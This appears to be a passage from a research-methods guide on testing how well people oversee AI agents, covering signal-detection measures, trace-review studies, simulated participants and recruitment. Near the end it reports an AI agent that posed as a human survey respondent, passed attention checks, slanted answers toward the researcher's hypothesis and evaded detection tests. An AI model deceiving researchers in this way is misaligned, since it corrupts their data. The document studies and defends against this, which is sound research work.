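Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from faulty and correct runs, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages (negative if it is below). The higher c is, the more evidence people need before they reject a run.

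Suppose that people judge 20 faulty and 20 correct ticket purchases with each of two interfaces.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs rejected (hits) | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Correct runs rejected (false alarms) | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| z(H) | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.25 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | −0.39 |

Interface B's users catch three more errors than A's, but they also reject four more correct purchases. Their sensitivity is slightly lower, so they catch more errors only because they are more suspicious. If A's users were equally suspicious, they would catch about 17 errors and reject about eight correct purchases, the same as B's users. A company could probably get B's catch rate by telling A's users to be more careful.

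These estimates are rough. If the 80 verdicts are independent, the difference in d′ is 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.6, so either interface could be considerably better. Even the difference in suspicion, 0.55 with a standard error of about 0.3, could be due to chance. The formulas also fail when people reject all or none of the runs of one kind, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of runs.

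*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same method on language models that review recommendations, and points out that accuracy can also change for either reason. A's and B's users have almost the same accuracy (75% and 72.5%), even though they behave differently.

### Three studies of how to present a trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the research agent with editable plans and approval requests. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so there were 28 participants in total.

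In the first study, participants began by running three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plans and try again. Among the attempts that finished, person and agent together failed:

- one of nine attempts to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket;
- five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site;
- ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

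In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. These failure rates depend on how often the agent went wrong as well as on what people noticed, so they don't measure how often people missed a mistake. Some participants also noticed a flaw and accepted it, including one who was content with five of the six relevant recipes.

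The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst. But each summary was used with different tasks, which could also explain the gap. Participants could answer that they had too little information to decide, and the researchers realised during the study that this was a valid answer for several tasks. It is better to decide before the first session which tasks it is valid for.

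The third study was a controlled comparison between the ordinary trace and a new interface that linked the checklist to the full trace. Each participant judged four finished runs with each interface, and half of the runs were faulty. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per run and didn't have to think aloud. In the table, the effect size g is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

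| | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken when people found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People found errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The reported percentages correspond to 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages also imply that participants found 13 of the 24 faulty runs with each interface, so there was no sign that the new one helped people catch more errors. The two extra correct verdicts came from correct runs, because participants wrongly rejected two of these with the ordinary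 trace and none with the new interface.

With 12 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Converted to percentage points, the interval for accuracy runs from about 12 points worse to 22 points better. Halving its width would take about 48 people, and reliably detecting a true gain of four points several hundred.

The other two effects are also uncertain. The interval for speed includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Each comparison uses only some of the verdicts, either 13 found errors or 11 missed errors per interface. The calculation also treats those verdicts as if they came from different people. Participants may also have missed different errors with one interface than with the other.

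Green ticks in the checklists may have contributed to participants' false confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The researchers made the checklists by hand but followed the agent's account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. The researchers also note that many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have made the interfaces look more alike than they would in everyday use.

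### Involving people in the plan

People who review a finished run have a lot to read at once, so involving them earlier might help. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people, who used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The experiment randomly varied whether participants could edit the assistant's plan and whether they could approve or correct each step, making four groups. The initial plan was flawed in three of the tasks.

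Neither kind of involvement made people better at judging when to trust the assistant. In all four groups, about half of the judgements about plans were right, mainly because people trusted nearly every plan. According to the published rates, participants in the two groups that couldn't edit distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ close to zero. But trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake, since one of the three still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs.

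Involving people raised the success rate on some tasks and lowered it on others. One plan, which combined two currency trades in a single step, never succeeded unedited but succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when people could edit it. Approving or correcting each step raised the success rate for planning a trip to Japan from about 5% to about 22%, because some people noticed that the assistant had chosen an unsuitable itinerary. But people who could edit a sound plan for setting an alarm often made it worse. The success rate was 89% to 95% when people couldn't edit the plan and 75% to 82% when they could.

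Participants who were more involved also reported a higher workload. Another reason to include correct runs is that a study with only faulty plans would not measure the damage people do to good ones.

### Delegation and invalid solutions

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) used a mistake that the agent makes by default, so the main task didn't need a seeded error. Twenty professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset didn't record who had left, as the task description explained. When given the task in a single prompt, the agent would invent a label from other columns and then predict that label from the same columns. The accuracy is about 90% or higher but meaningless, because the model only recovers the rule that created the label.

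Fifteen participants produced a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the 11 people who made them noticed it, although four counted as experts based on their self-rated skills. Two of the 11, who both handed in complete solutions, had asked agents to check the work, but the checks did not reveal the flaw.

The study's clearest pattern was that people who kept more decisions for themselves understood the result better (a correlation of 0.73), though they also finished less of the task (−0.59). Two designers handed in complete solutions but couldn't explain how their models worked. Experts scored 51% on questions about their own solution, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero.

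The evidence is weaker for another claim in the paper's abstract, that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants with a good understanding scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in the advertising experiment, people chose how much to delegate, so any difference may reflect prior differences between the participants rather than an effect of delegating. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

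Participants also reviewed a prepared plan and notebook without AI, and this time the researchers planted the flaws. About 70% of participants spotted that an analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use the software under study. Nobody spotted that the text misdescribed a correlation of almost zero. A careful reader can see the first flaw, but finding the second requires comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. A test of oversight should include both kinds, because a reviewer who catches the first may still miss the second.

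### Oversight outside the laboratory

In everyday use, most of an agent's runs may be correct, and its user is often doing something else. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Eleven said they switched to other work while the agent ran. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, but participants mostly found its trace hard to follow.

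The earlier example shows how much the rarity of errors alone could lower the catch rate. Suppose the users of interface A review 1,000 ticket purchases, of which 20 are faulty. If they behave as they did in the laboratory, they will catch 14 errors but also reject 196 correct purchases. Few people would keep rejecting that many. If they become less suspicious and reject only 2% of correct purchases, then with the same d′ of 1.37 they will catch about five of the 20 errors. Their catch rate falls from 70% to 25% even though they are just as good at telling faulty purchases from correct ones.

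In comparable experiments, people have done about as badly as this calculation suggests. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from students who looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them. Majority votes among seven students missed slightly more, because voting amplifies an error that most people make. Adding more reviewers may therefore not help catch rare mistakes.

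Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on a working platform where people label medical images. They mixed images with known answers into the ordinary work and gave feedback on them. About 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. When the share of cancerous images among the known ones was raised from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of the cancerous images in their ordinary work. Researchers could use the same method to test oversight of agents, but inserted tests can change the behaviour they are meant to measure, as they did here.

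Inserted tests may not be an easy way to improve oversight either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding known cases to the images did not improve detection compared with having two people screen them.

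A ticket seller that wants to measure how carefully customers normally check an agent's bookings should insert few errors and hold back feedback until the end. Customers could agree beforehand that some bookings will be tests, and the seller could block payment on those so that nobody receives the wrong tickets. If 500 customers each review 20 bookings and 1% of the bookings contain an inserted error, there will be 100 errors to catch. A catch rate of around 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The seller should also audit a random sample of the other bookings that customers accepted, to see whether the agent's own errors that customers miss resemble the inserted ones.

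Researchers could measure the effect of divided attention by giving a randomly chosen half of participants other work to do while the agent runs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had everyone in their first study run three tasks at once, so they had no comparison group that ran only one.

Reviewers who catch many of the agent's mistakes may still not improve results, because they may also cancel correct bookings or spoil them with changes. To test whether review helps, the seller could let a random share of low-cost, refundable bookings go through without it. Review is worthwhile if the reviewed bookings end up with fewer wrong tickets than the unreviewed ones, and the reduction justifies the customers' time.

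## Piloting with simulated participants

Before a ticket seller plants errors in 500 customers' bookings, it should run a pilot, a small trial of the study, to check that the errors display properly and that the logs record what customers do. A language model can simulate some of the pilot's participants by reading the instructions, using the agent and filling in the questionnaire. Simulated runs are cheap, and nobody is harmed if the agent misbehaves. But researchers risk treating the simulated answers as evidence about people.

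### How a generative agent is built

The best-known design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a small game town with characters played by a language model. A model has no memory beyond its current input, so each character needed extra software. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) describes the main parts, which would work as follows in a simulated ticket buyer.

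1. The persona is a short description of the character, here Ruth, a retired teacher of 68 who wants two hours inside the museum with her sister.
2. The memory stores what Ruth sees and does, one entry at a time, such as "the museum closes at five".
3. Retrieval selects the few entries that matter now, because the full record would soon be too long for the model. The original system scored each entry by how recent, important and relevant it was.
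4. Reflection draws general conclusions from the entries, such as "this agent ignores opening hours", and stores them as new memories.
5. Planning turns all this into intentions, first roughly and then in detail. Ruth will check the time, then the price, then decide.
6. The model produces an action, such as rejecting the four o'clock tickets, and the result goes into the memory.

If retrieval misses the entry with the closing time, Ruth will approve the wrong tickets, and the mistake would look like human carelessness. Many simulated participants are simpler than Ruth and have only a persona and the study's materials. This is often enough for a one-hour study, which fits into the model's input.

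The evaluations in *Generative Agents* suggested that its characters behaved believably. A pilot meant to predict people's answers also needs to be accurate.

### What the accuracy figure is relative to

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simulations match particular people. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a model each person's interview transcript and told it to imitate that person. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper, which uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

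The first version became known for an accuracy of 85%, which Henning and Camerer (2026) cite in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* without saying what it is relative to. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since nobody should expect a simulation to predict answers that people change. But it also makes weak predictions look good, as the revised figures show.

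| Source of the prediction | Matching answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

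Predicting the most common answer for everybody, with no information about the individual, scores 75% on the relative scale, so the interview adds about 12 points. Simulations built from a random fifth of each transcript still matched 67.1% of answers, so most of that gain doesn't require a two-hour interview.

In the economic games, no simulation predicted people's choices more closely than the sample average did, however much information about the person the model was given. Using an agent is probably more like playing these games than answering a survey, since it involves choices with consequences.

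The simulations also exaggerated the effects in the five experiments. Relative to the spread of answers, the median effect was 8.2 times as large as the human one with demographic facts alone, and 4.9 times as large with the interview and survey answers. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who relies on an effect 4.9 times too large will recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required, for example 100 instead of 2,400.

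### What simulated societies show about autonomy

In the game town of *Generative Agents*, the researchers wrote the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party into one character's description. Without further instructions, the agents spread the invitation, and several turned up at the right time. This shows that agents can keep up a coherent activity for days without a human message, but it doesn't show whether they would have thought of a party themselves, or what they would do with tools and permissions that the game lacked.

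As with the posts on Moltbook, behaviour that looks like initiative can come from a persona, as the party did, or from the training data. It can also come from the rules of the simulation. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the order in which agents act, the messages they can see and the information they start with can dominate the result. Suppose ten simulated buyers each want one of the last five tickets and always act in the same order. The same five will always miss out, and their complaints may look like a spontaneous conflict. Rerunning the simulation with the buyers in random order would expose the cause.

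*Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) criticises the fixed tasks and narrow measures of most simulations and argues for worlds that change along with their agents. Such worlds might reveal more about open-ended behaviour, but they would be poorly suited to piloting because a pilot has to follow the same protocol as the study.

Simulated groups can also fail to do what human groups do. Henning and Camerer describe a laboratory market in which people often drive the price of an asset to about three times its underlying value before it crashes. When six language models played the traders, they mostly traded close to that value, and none reproduced the human bubble. Researchers who had piloted the market only with models might have concluded that it doesn't produce bubbles.

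### How often simulations reproduce published experiments

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments on judgement, strategic games and social psychology, with over 6,000 trials in total. It gave ten models the original materials and kept the original sample sizes and statistical tests. It varied what the models were told about the participant they were simulating: nothing, only that it was "a human participant", demographic facts, or those facts and a life story.

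The benchmark has two measures of agreement. The Probability Alignment Score covers whether humans and simulations support the same conclusion about an effect's existence. For each of them, the researchers calculate how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. They convert this ratio, Λ, into a probability that the effect exists, π = Λ / (1 + Λ). In its basic form, the score is the probability that both have the effect or both lack it:

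agreement = π(human) × π(simulated) + (1 − π(human)) × (1 − π(simulated))

If the human data favour an effect by 99 to 1 and the simulated data favour no effect by 4 to 1, the probabilities of an effect are 0.99 and 0.2, and the score is about 0.21. The full version also gives a score near zero when the simulated effect is in the opposite direction to the human one.

The Effect Consistency Score compares the sizes of human and simulated effects. It multiplies the correlation between them by a factor that penalises differences in their average and spread. For example, if three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the simulated effects are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, but the penalty factor lowers the score to 0.08.

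Gemini 3 Flash, given demographic facts, scored highest on conclusions, at 0.53. Claude Haiku 4.5, told only to act as a participant, scored highest on effect sizes, at 0.265. A perfect repetition with new human samples would score about 0.93 on effect sizes, because human results vary too. Simulations tended to reproduce an effect closely or miss it almost entirely. Demographic facts improved agreement on conclusions for nine of the ten models, but life stories helped some models and hurt others.

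HumanStudy-Bench seems to contradict the interview study. In the interview study, Park and colleagues found simulated effects that were far too large but in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92 across five experiments. In HumanStudy-Bench, Liu and colleagues found several simulations whose effects were about the right size overall, but no correlation above 0.31. One reason may be that a correlation based on five experiments is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval around 0.92 running from 0.2 to 0.99. The two projects also used different models and kinds of experiment. Until somebody explains the difference, a researcher shouldn't drop a condition from a study of agents just because it did badly in simulation.

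A simulation can also appear to match human results without responding to the treatment. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) propose comparing every simulation with a constant prediction of zero effect. Suppose the human effect is 3 points with a standard error of 1, and the researcher accepts any simulation that is demonstrably within 5 points of it. The zero prediction passes because the one-sided 95% upper bound on the human effect is 3 + 1.645 × 1 = 4.645 points, which is less than 5.

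They applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. GPT-4 passed 58, but reporting only that number would have been misleading, because the zero prediction passed 72, including 42 of the same 58. GPT-4's predictions still showed some real response to the treatments. They passed 16 comparisons that the zero prediction failed, when fewer than two would be expected by chance, and they had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects.

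### When the treatment changes the simulated person

Random assignment works because people's pasts are fixed before the treatment begins. For a simulated person, the prompt may give only an age and a sex, and the model makes up the rest of that person's past as it responds, after reading the treatment.

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) illustrate the consequences with two health-coaching agents, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and one that uses general terms. Both talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model playing him has learned from text in which mostly serious athletes discuss training technically, so it may play an athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the general one. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please. The experiment looks randomised but has the same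 weakness as a comparison between people who chose their own coach.

The same could happen in the ticket study. Suppose one version of the agent explains its choices in technical language and the other in plain language, and the style doesn't affect anyone's ability to catch mistakes. In these invented figures, the simulation still shows an effect.

| | Technical language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
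| Simulated buyers who have used agents before | 55% | 30% |
| Catch rate of experienced buyers | 60% | 60% |
| Catch rate of inexperienced buyers | 40% | 40% |
| Overall catch rate | 51% | 46% |

The five-point difference comes entirely from the mix of buyers. More runs would only make the false result look more certain.

Researchers can detect this drift with negative controls, which are outcomes that the treatment cannot affect. A ten-minute session can't change how many times someone used an agent last year, so the answers should have the same distribution in both conditions. Lin and colleagues measure the gap as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. In the table, that is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so a quarter of the buyers in one condition would have to change their answers to match the other condition.

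"Do you trust AI?" is useless as a negative control, because the session may really change the answer. A question about citizenship avoids this problem, but it may be too unrelated to the outcome to detect the drift. The researcher should ask the control question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that it can't affect the main answer. As with checks for model updates, the gap between conditions has to be clearly larger than the gap between two batches from the same condition.

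Lin and colleagues ran such checks on several models. In one test, simulated people talked to an agent that praised or criticised a book or film, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. In another, the simulated people read a leading statement before a survey question. For most models, answers to control questions on topics such as race, party and citizenship differed between conditions, though the size of the gap varied widely.

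Their remedy is to specify more of the simulated person's traits in advance. The researcher asks the simulated people in both conditions about a trait, picks one of the answers at random, writes it into the persona for both conditions and repeats the process. This often reduced the drift, and the estimated effects changed over the first few rounds before settling. Questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome helped most. General facts such as region, income and education sometimes made the drift worse at first.

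Longer personas also have a drawback. George Gui and Olivier Toubia found in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) that simulated people give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. For example, a simulated buyer whose persona includes "has used agents twice" may bring that up at every step.

### When simulated results can replace human ones

Simulations sometimes understate effects. In a social-norm experiment that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali examined, information about other people's views shifted a measure of people's beliefs by 0.351 standard deviations, but by only 0.065 among participants simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated effects by dividing them all by the same number.

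*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out what must be true for simulated outcomes to replace human ones. A researcher can use past experiments that have both kinds of outcome to learn how to convert simulated outcomes into human ones, then apply that conversion to a new simulation. The simulation therefore doesn't have to match people exactly. This method gives the right average effect under two conditions.

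The first condition, surrogacy, is that among people with the same traits and the same simulated outcome, the treatment makes no further difference to the real outcome. This would fail if real buyers got tired of approval requests and simulated buyers never did. The second, comparability, is that the conversion remains correct in the new simulation. It might not if the researcher learned it from students and applied it to pensioners.

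Researchers can partly test surrogacy on past experiments. If the converted predictions are too high or too low on average in either condition, surrogacy has failed or the conversion is wrong. But passing the test on old treatments doesn't establish that a new one will work the same way. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new treatments, where simulation could be most useful.

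They tried the method on 417 old experiments by the website Upworthy, which had shown visitors different headlines for the same article. Headlines phrased as questions lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions implied a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. The two most flexible conversions raised the estimated fall to 0.072 and 0.079 points, about two thirds of the human effect. The paper still describes the gap as closed, because the remaining difference could be due to chance.

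Researchers who can test the new treatment on some real people can use a simpler correction, the same one that works for a model's message labels. Suppose a new approval screen raises the share of mistakes that simulated buyers catch by 12 percentage points. The researchers also test a random sample from the population that the personas represent, and simulate those same people. The real people improve by 5 points and their simulated versions by 11. The simulation is therefore 6 points too high where the researchers can check it, and the corrected estimate is

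12 + (5 − 11) = 6 points

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. On average, it removes even the bias from drifting personas, because the 12 and the 11 contain the same bias. The sum is equivalent to 5 + (12 − 11), so the simulation adds only one point to the human estimate. That point adjusts for the difference between the people tested and the larger simulated group.

The correction makes the result more precise only if the simulation predicts individuals well. Suppose the human estimate alone has a standard error of 4 points, the simulated answers are as spread out as the real ones, and the simulation is large enough to add almost no error of its own. If the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is 0.8, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. At 0.5 it stays at 4, and at 0.3 it rises to about 4.7, which is worse than using the human data alone. Researchers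 can prevent this by giving the simulated part less weight when the correlation is low.

Both methods still require human data. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the human sample size by weighing its cost against the expected loss from a wrong decision. Testing more people is worthwhile when a mistake would cause a large loss or the treatment is unlike earlier ones.

### Simulated users in tests of agents

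Developers already use simulated people to test agents. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent handles customer requests under a company's rules while a second model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated users varied less in their behaviour than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, and many rated the agent more favourably.

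*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points when a different model played the user. Compared with tests on people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulation overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. A pilot with simulated users could therefore miss problems that affect some participants more than others.

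*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful comparison of simulated and real users for planning an experiment, because its users and agents work together in a shared workspace. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the literature review for a research paper. In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the user and had information the agent lacked, such as the user's preferences. In the real version, 99 people took part in 150 sessions. The researchers then labelled the agents' failures in 150 sessions of each kind.

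| Kind of failure | Sessions with real users | Sessions with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 65% | 80% |
| Keeping track of the situation | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | 39% | 43% |
| Understanding the tools and their limits | 28% | 13% |
| Adapting to the user | 16% | 11% |

The simulation found broadly the right problems. The two versions' rankings of 26 detailed error types had a correlation of 0.80. But the simulation found fewer than half as many tool failures, perhaps because it replaced live services such as Google Maps with fixed databases.

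The two versions differed more in whether the work got finished. Real users always got a result, which the researchers attribute to the users' determination to complete the task. With simulated users and a limit of 30 steps, the same agent delivered 74% of the travel plans, 89% of the data analyses and 97% of the reviews. Anyone relying on these figures from a pilot would have predicted a serious problem with unfinished travel plans that didn't occur with real users.

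### The case for simulation and the case against

Henning and Camerer are optimistic about simulated participants, and want researchers to try out many designs on them quickly before running the human experiments. Simulations could also cover situations that researchers can't ethically or practically create, and populations that are hard to reach. For example, researchers could test an adviser with a hidden goal on simulated people before it gives bad advice to real ones. Henning and Camerer see the known flaws as problems to work on, and point out that researchers have often fixed such flaws within months.

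More capable models are not necessarily better simulated participants. Liu and colleagues found no tendency for larger models to agree more closely with people. Park and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given demographic facts, reproduced the spread of people's answers fairly well, while answers from the newer Claude Opus 5.5 had only 70% of the human spread. Lin and colleagues attribute drift to a strength of language models, their ability to infer what a prompt leaves out. In the film test, the two weakest models drifted least, although one of them drifted most in the survey test.

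Critics mainly worry that fluent transcripts make a simulation seem more valid than it is. Li and Tao note that researchers often support their claims with a few selected conversations, without showing how much the results vary between runs or with small changes in wording. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about people from simulations, but it matters less for a pilot that looks for faults in the study itself, because the researcher can check directly whether a button is broken or a log file is empty.

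### What a pilot can settle

A simulated buyer in the ticket study should use the same screens and sandbox as the real participants, because this exposes several kinds of fault.

| Fault | Sign in a simulated run |
|---|---|
| Broken instructions | The buyer looks for a button that doesn't exist or asks for a fact the instructions left out |
| Loophole | The buyer earns the bonus for catching errors by rejecting every booking |
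| Missing log | The transcript contains a refused payment, but the database doesn't |
| Wrong treatment | A buyer who should approve only the plan gets a request at every step |
| Unfinished session | The agent waits for an answer and the questionnaire never opens |

If a fault affects 5% of sessions, 100 independent runs have a 99% chance of including it at least once. The chance is lower with simulated users, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. Simulated users are also unusually cooperative, so some should have instructions to type only three words, change their mind about the day, ignore a question or close the browser halfway through.

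The researcher should read the transcript before changing anything, because the fault may be in the simulated user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated users that reveal information too early, invent facts about their situation or stop before the task is finished. A simulated buyer who mentions the museum's closing time without having seen it will make the agent look more careful than it is.

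A successful simulated run is much weaker evidence than a failed one. A model may follow instructions that would confuse a pensioner, and its working speed doesn't indicate how long a person will take. It may read all 40 steps of a trace that most buyers would skip, so it can't show whether a seeded error is too easy or too hard for people to find. Researchers also need real people to study boredom, effort and the experience of being let down by an agent, and to measure the size of any effect. After the simulated runs, the researcher should have a few people from the intended population go through the whole study, then ask them what they thought they had to do.

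## Recruiting, assigning and analysing

Once the pilot works, the researcher must decide whom to recruit and how many people the study needs. Suppose a ticket seller wants to test a checking assistant, a second agent that points out possible mistakes in the first agent's bookings. Each participant reviews several bookings, one of which contains a seeded error. The seller expects 50% of participants to catch the error without the assistant and wants to know whether the assistant raises this to 65%.

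### Skill with AI

A person who uses AI badly may get little from the assistant. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) defines skill with AI as the ability to write clear, goal-oriented prompts and to check the output.

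General ability is a poor proxy for this skill. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann had 667 people solve reasoning problems alone and with AI, and could distinguish the two abilities. Participants who were better at understanding other people's perspectives did better with AI, but not alone. The ticket seller could instead use a short practical test, such as getting a chatbot to plan a day trip within a budget. This measures the skill directly without alerting people to the seeded error.

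Random assignment balances skill on average, but the groups in a small study can still differ by chance. If ten of 20 participants are skilled, there is an 18% chance that one group will get at least seven of them. The researcher can prevent this by stratifying, which means dividing people by skill first, then randomly assigning half of each category to the assistant. Adjusting for skill in the analysis also makes the estimate more precise. If skill explains a fifth of the variation in who catches the error, the study needs about a fifth fewer people.

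Researchers can also train participants. Hong and colleagues gave all 153 of their laboratory novices four hours of LLM training before assigning them to groups. If they had trained only the LLM group, they would have measured the combined effect of LLMs and training.

Even brief training can affect whether participants use an LLM and how well they perform. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) gave 164 law students an exam under one of three conditions: no LLM, optional LLM access, or optional access plus about ten minutes of training. Access alone did not improve grades. Training raised the share of students who used the LLM from 26% to 41%, and trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access.

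Other trials of guidance have had conflicting results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one by Gan and colleagues, in which 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering. AI with a structured guide to prompting raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for AI without the guide. But when 572 students learned some Esperanto in a trial by Franco and colleagues, neither ChatGPT alone nor ChatGPT with brief written guidance improved their exam results. Researchers should therefore test participants again after training instead of assuming the training worked.

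Training also changes what the study estimates. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that people often confuse how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform after several years of practice. To learn about a launch next month, the seller should recruit ordinary customers. Experienced users would be better for learning about the longer term, because an hour of training can't replace years of use.

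### Participants who use a language model, or are one

Many researchers recruit through online panels, companies that pay people to take part in studies. Some participants ask a chatbot for help, and some may be bots. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that completed surveys as an invented person. It remembered its earlier answers and typed letter by letter, with occasional typos. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17.

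The agent could also infer the researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that support it. Suppose the checking assistant is useless, but 6% of participants are agents that always catch the seeded error when they have the assistant and always miss it when they don't. The assistant will appear to raise the catch rate by six percentage points. Agents that ignore the treatment would instead make a real effect look smaller.

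Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that monitors its members. Their objection is reasonable, although one of them works for the panel company Prolific and another has advised it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that outside researchers couldn't check these figures because Prolific had not given them access to its detection tool.

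Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the best estimates so far of how often AI agents answer online surveys, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught many agents and few people. The tests included checks for unnatural typing and instructions hidden in transparent text that only an agent would read. Every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the in-person participants. Across seven online platforms, failure rates ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

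A failed test doesn't prove that a participant is an agent. If 2.4% of Prolific's human participants also fail, then agents make up about 3.7% of its sample, and about two in five of those who fail are people. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Prolific's failure rate and the in-person rate.

The tests never caught an agent whose designer knew all of them. The agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents couldn't make a profit from surveys. That argument is weaker for an hour-long study of agents because the study would pay much more.

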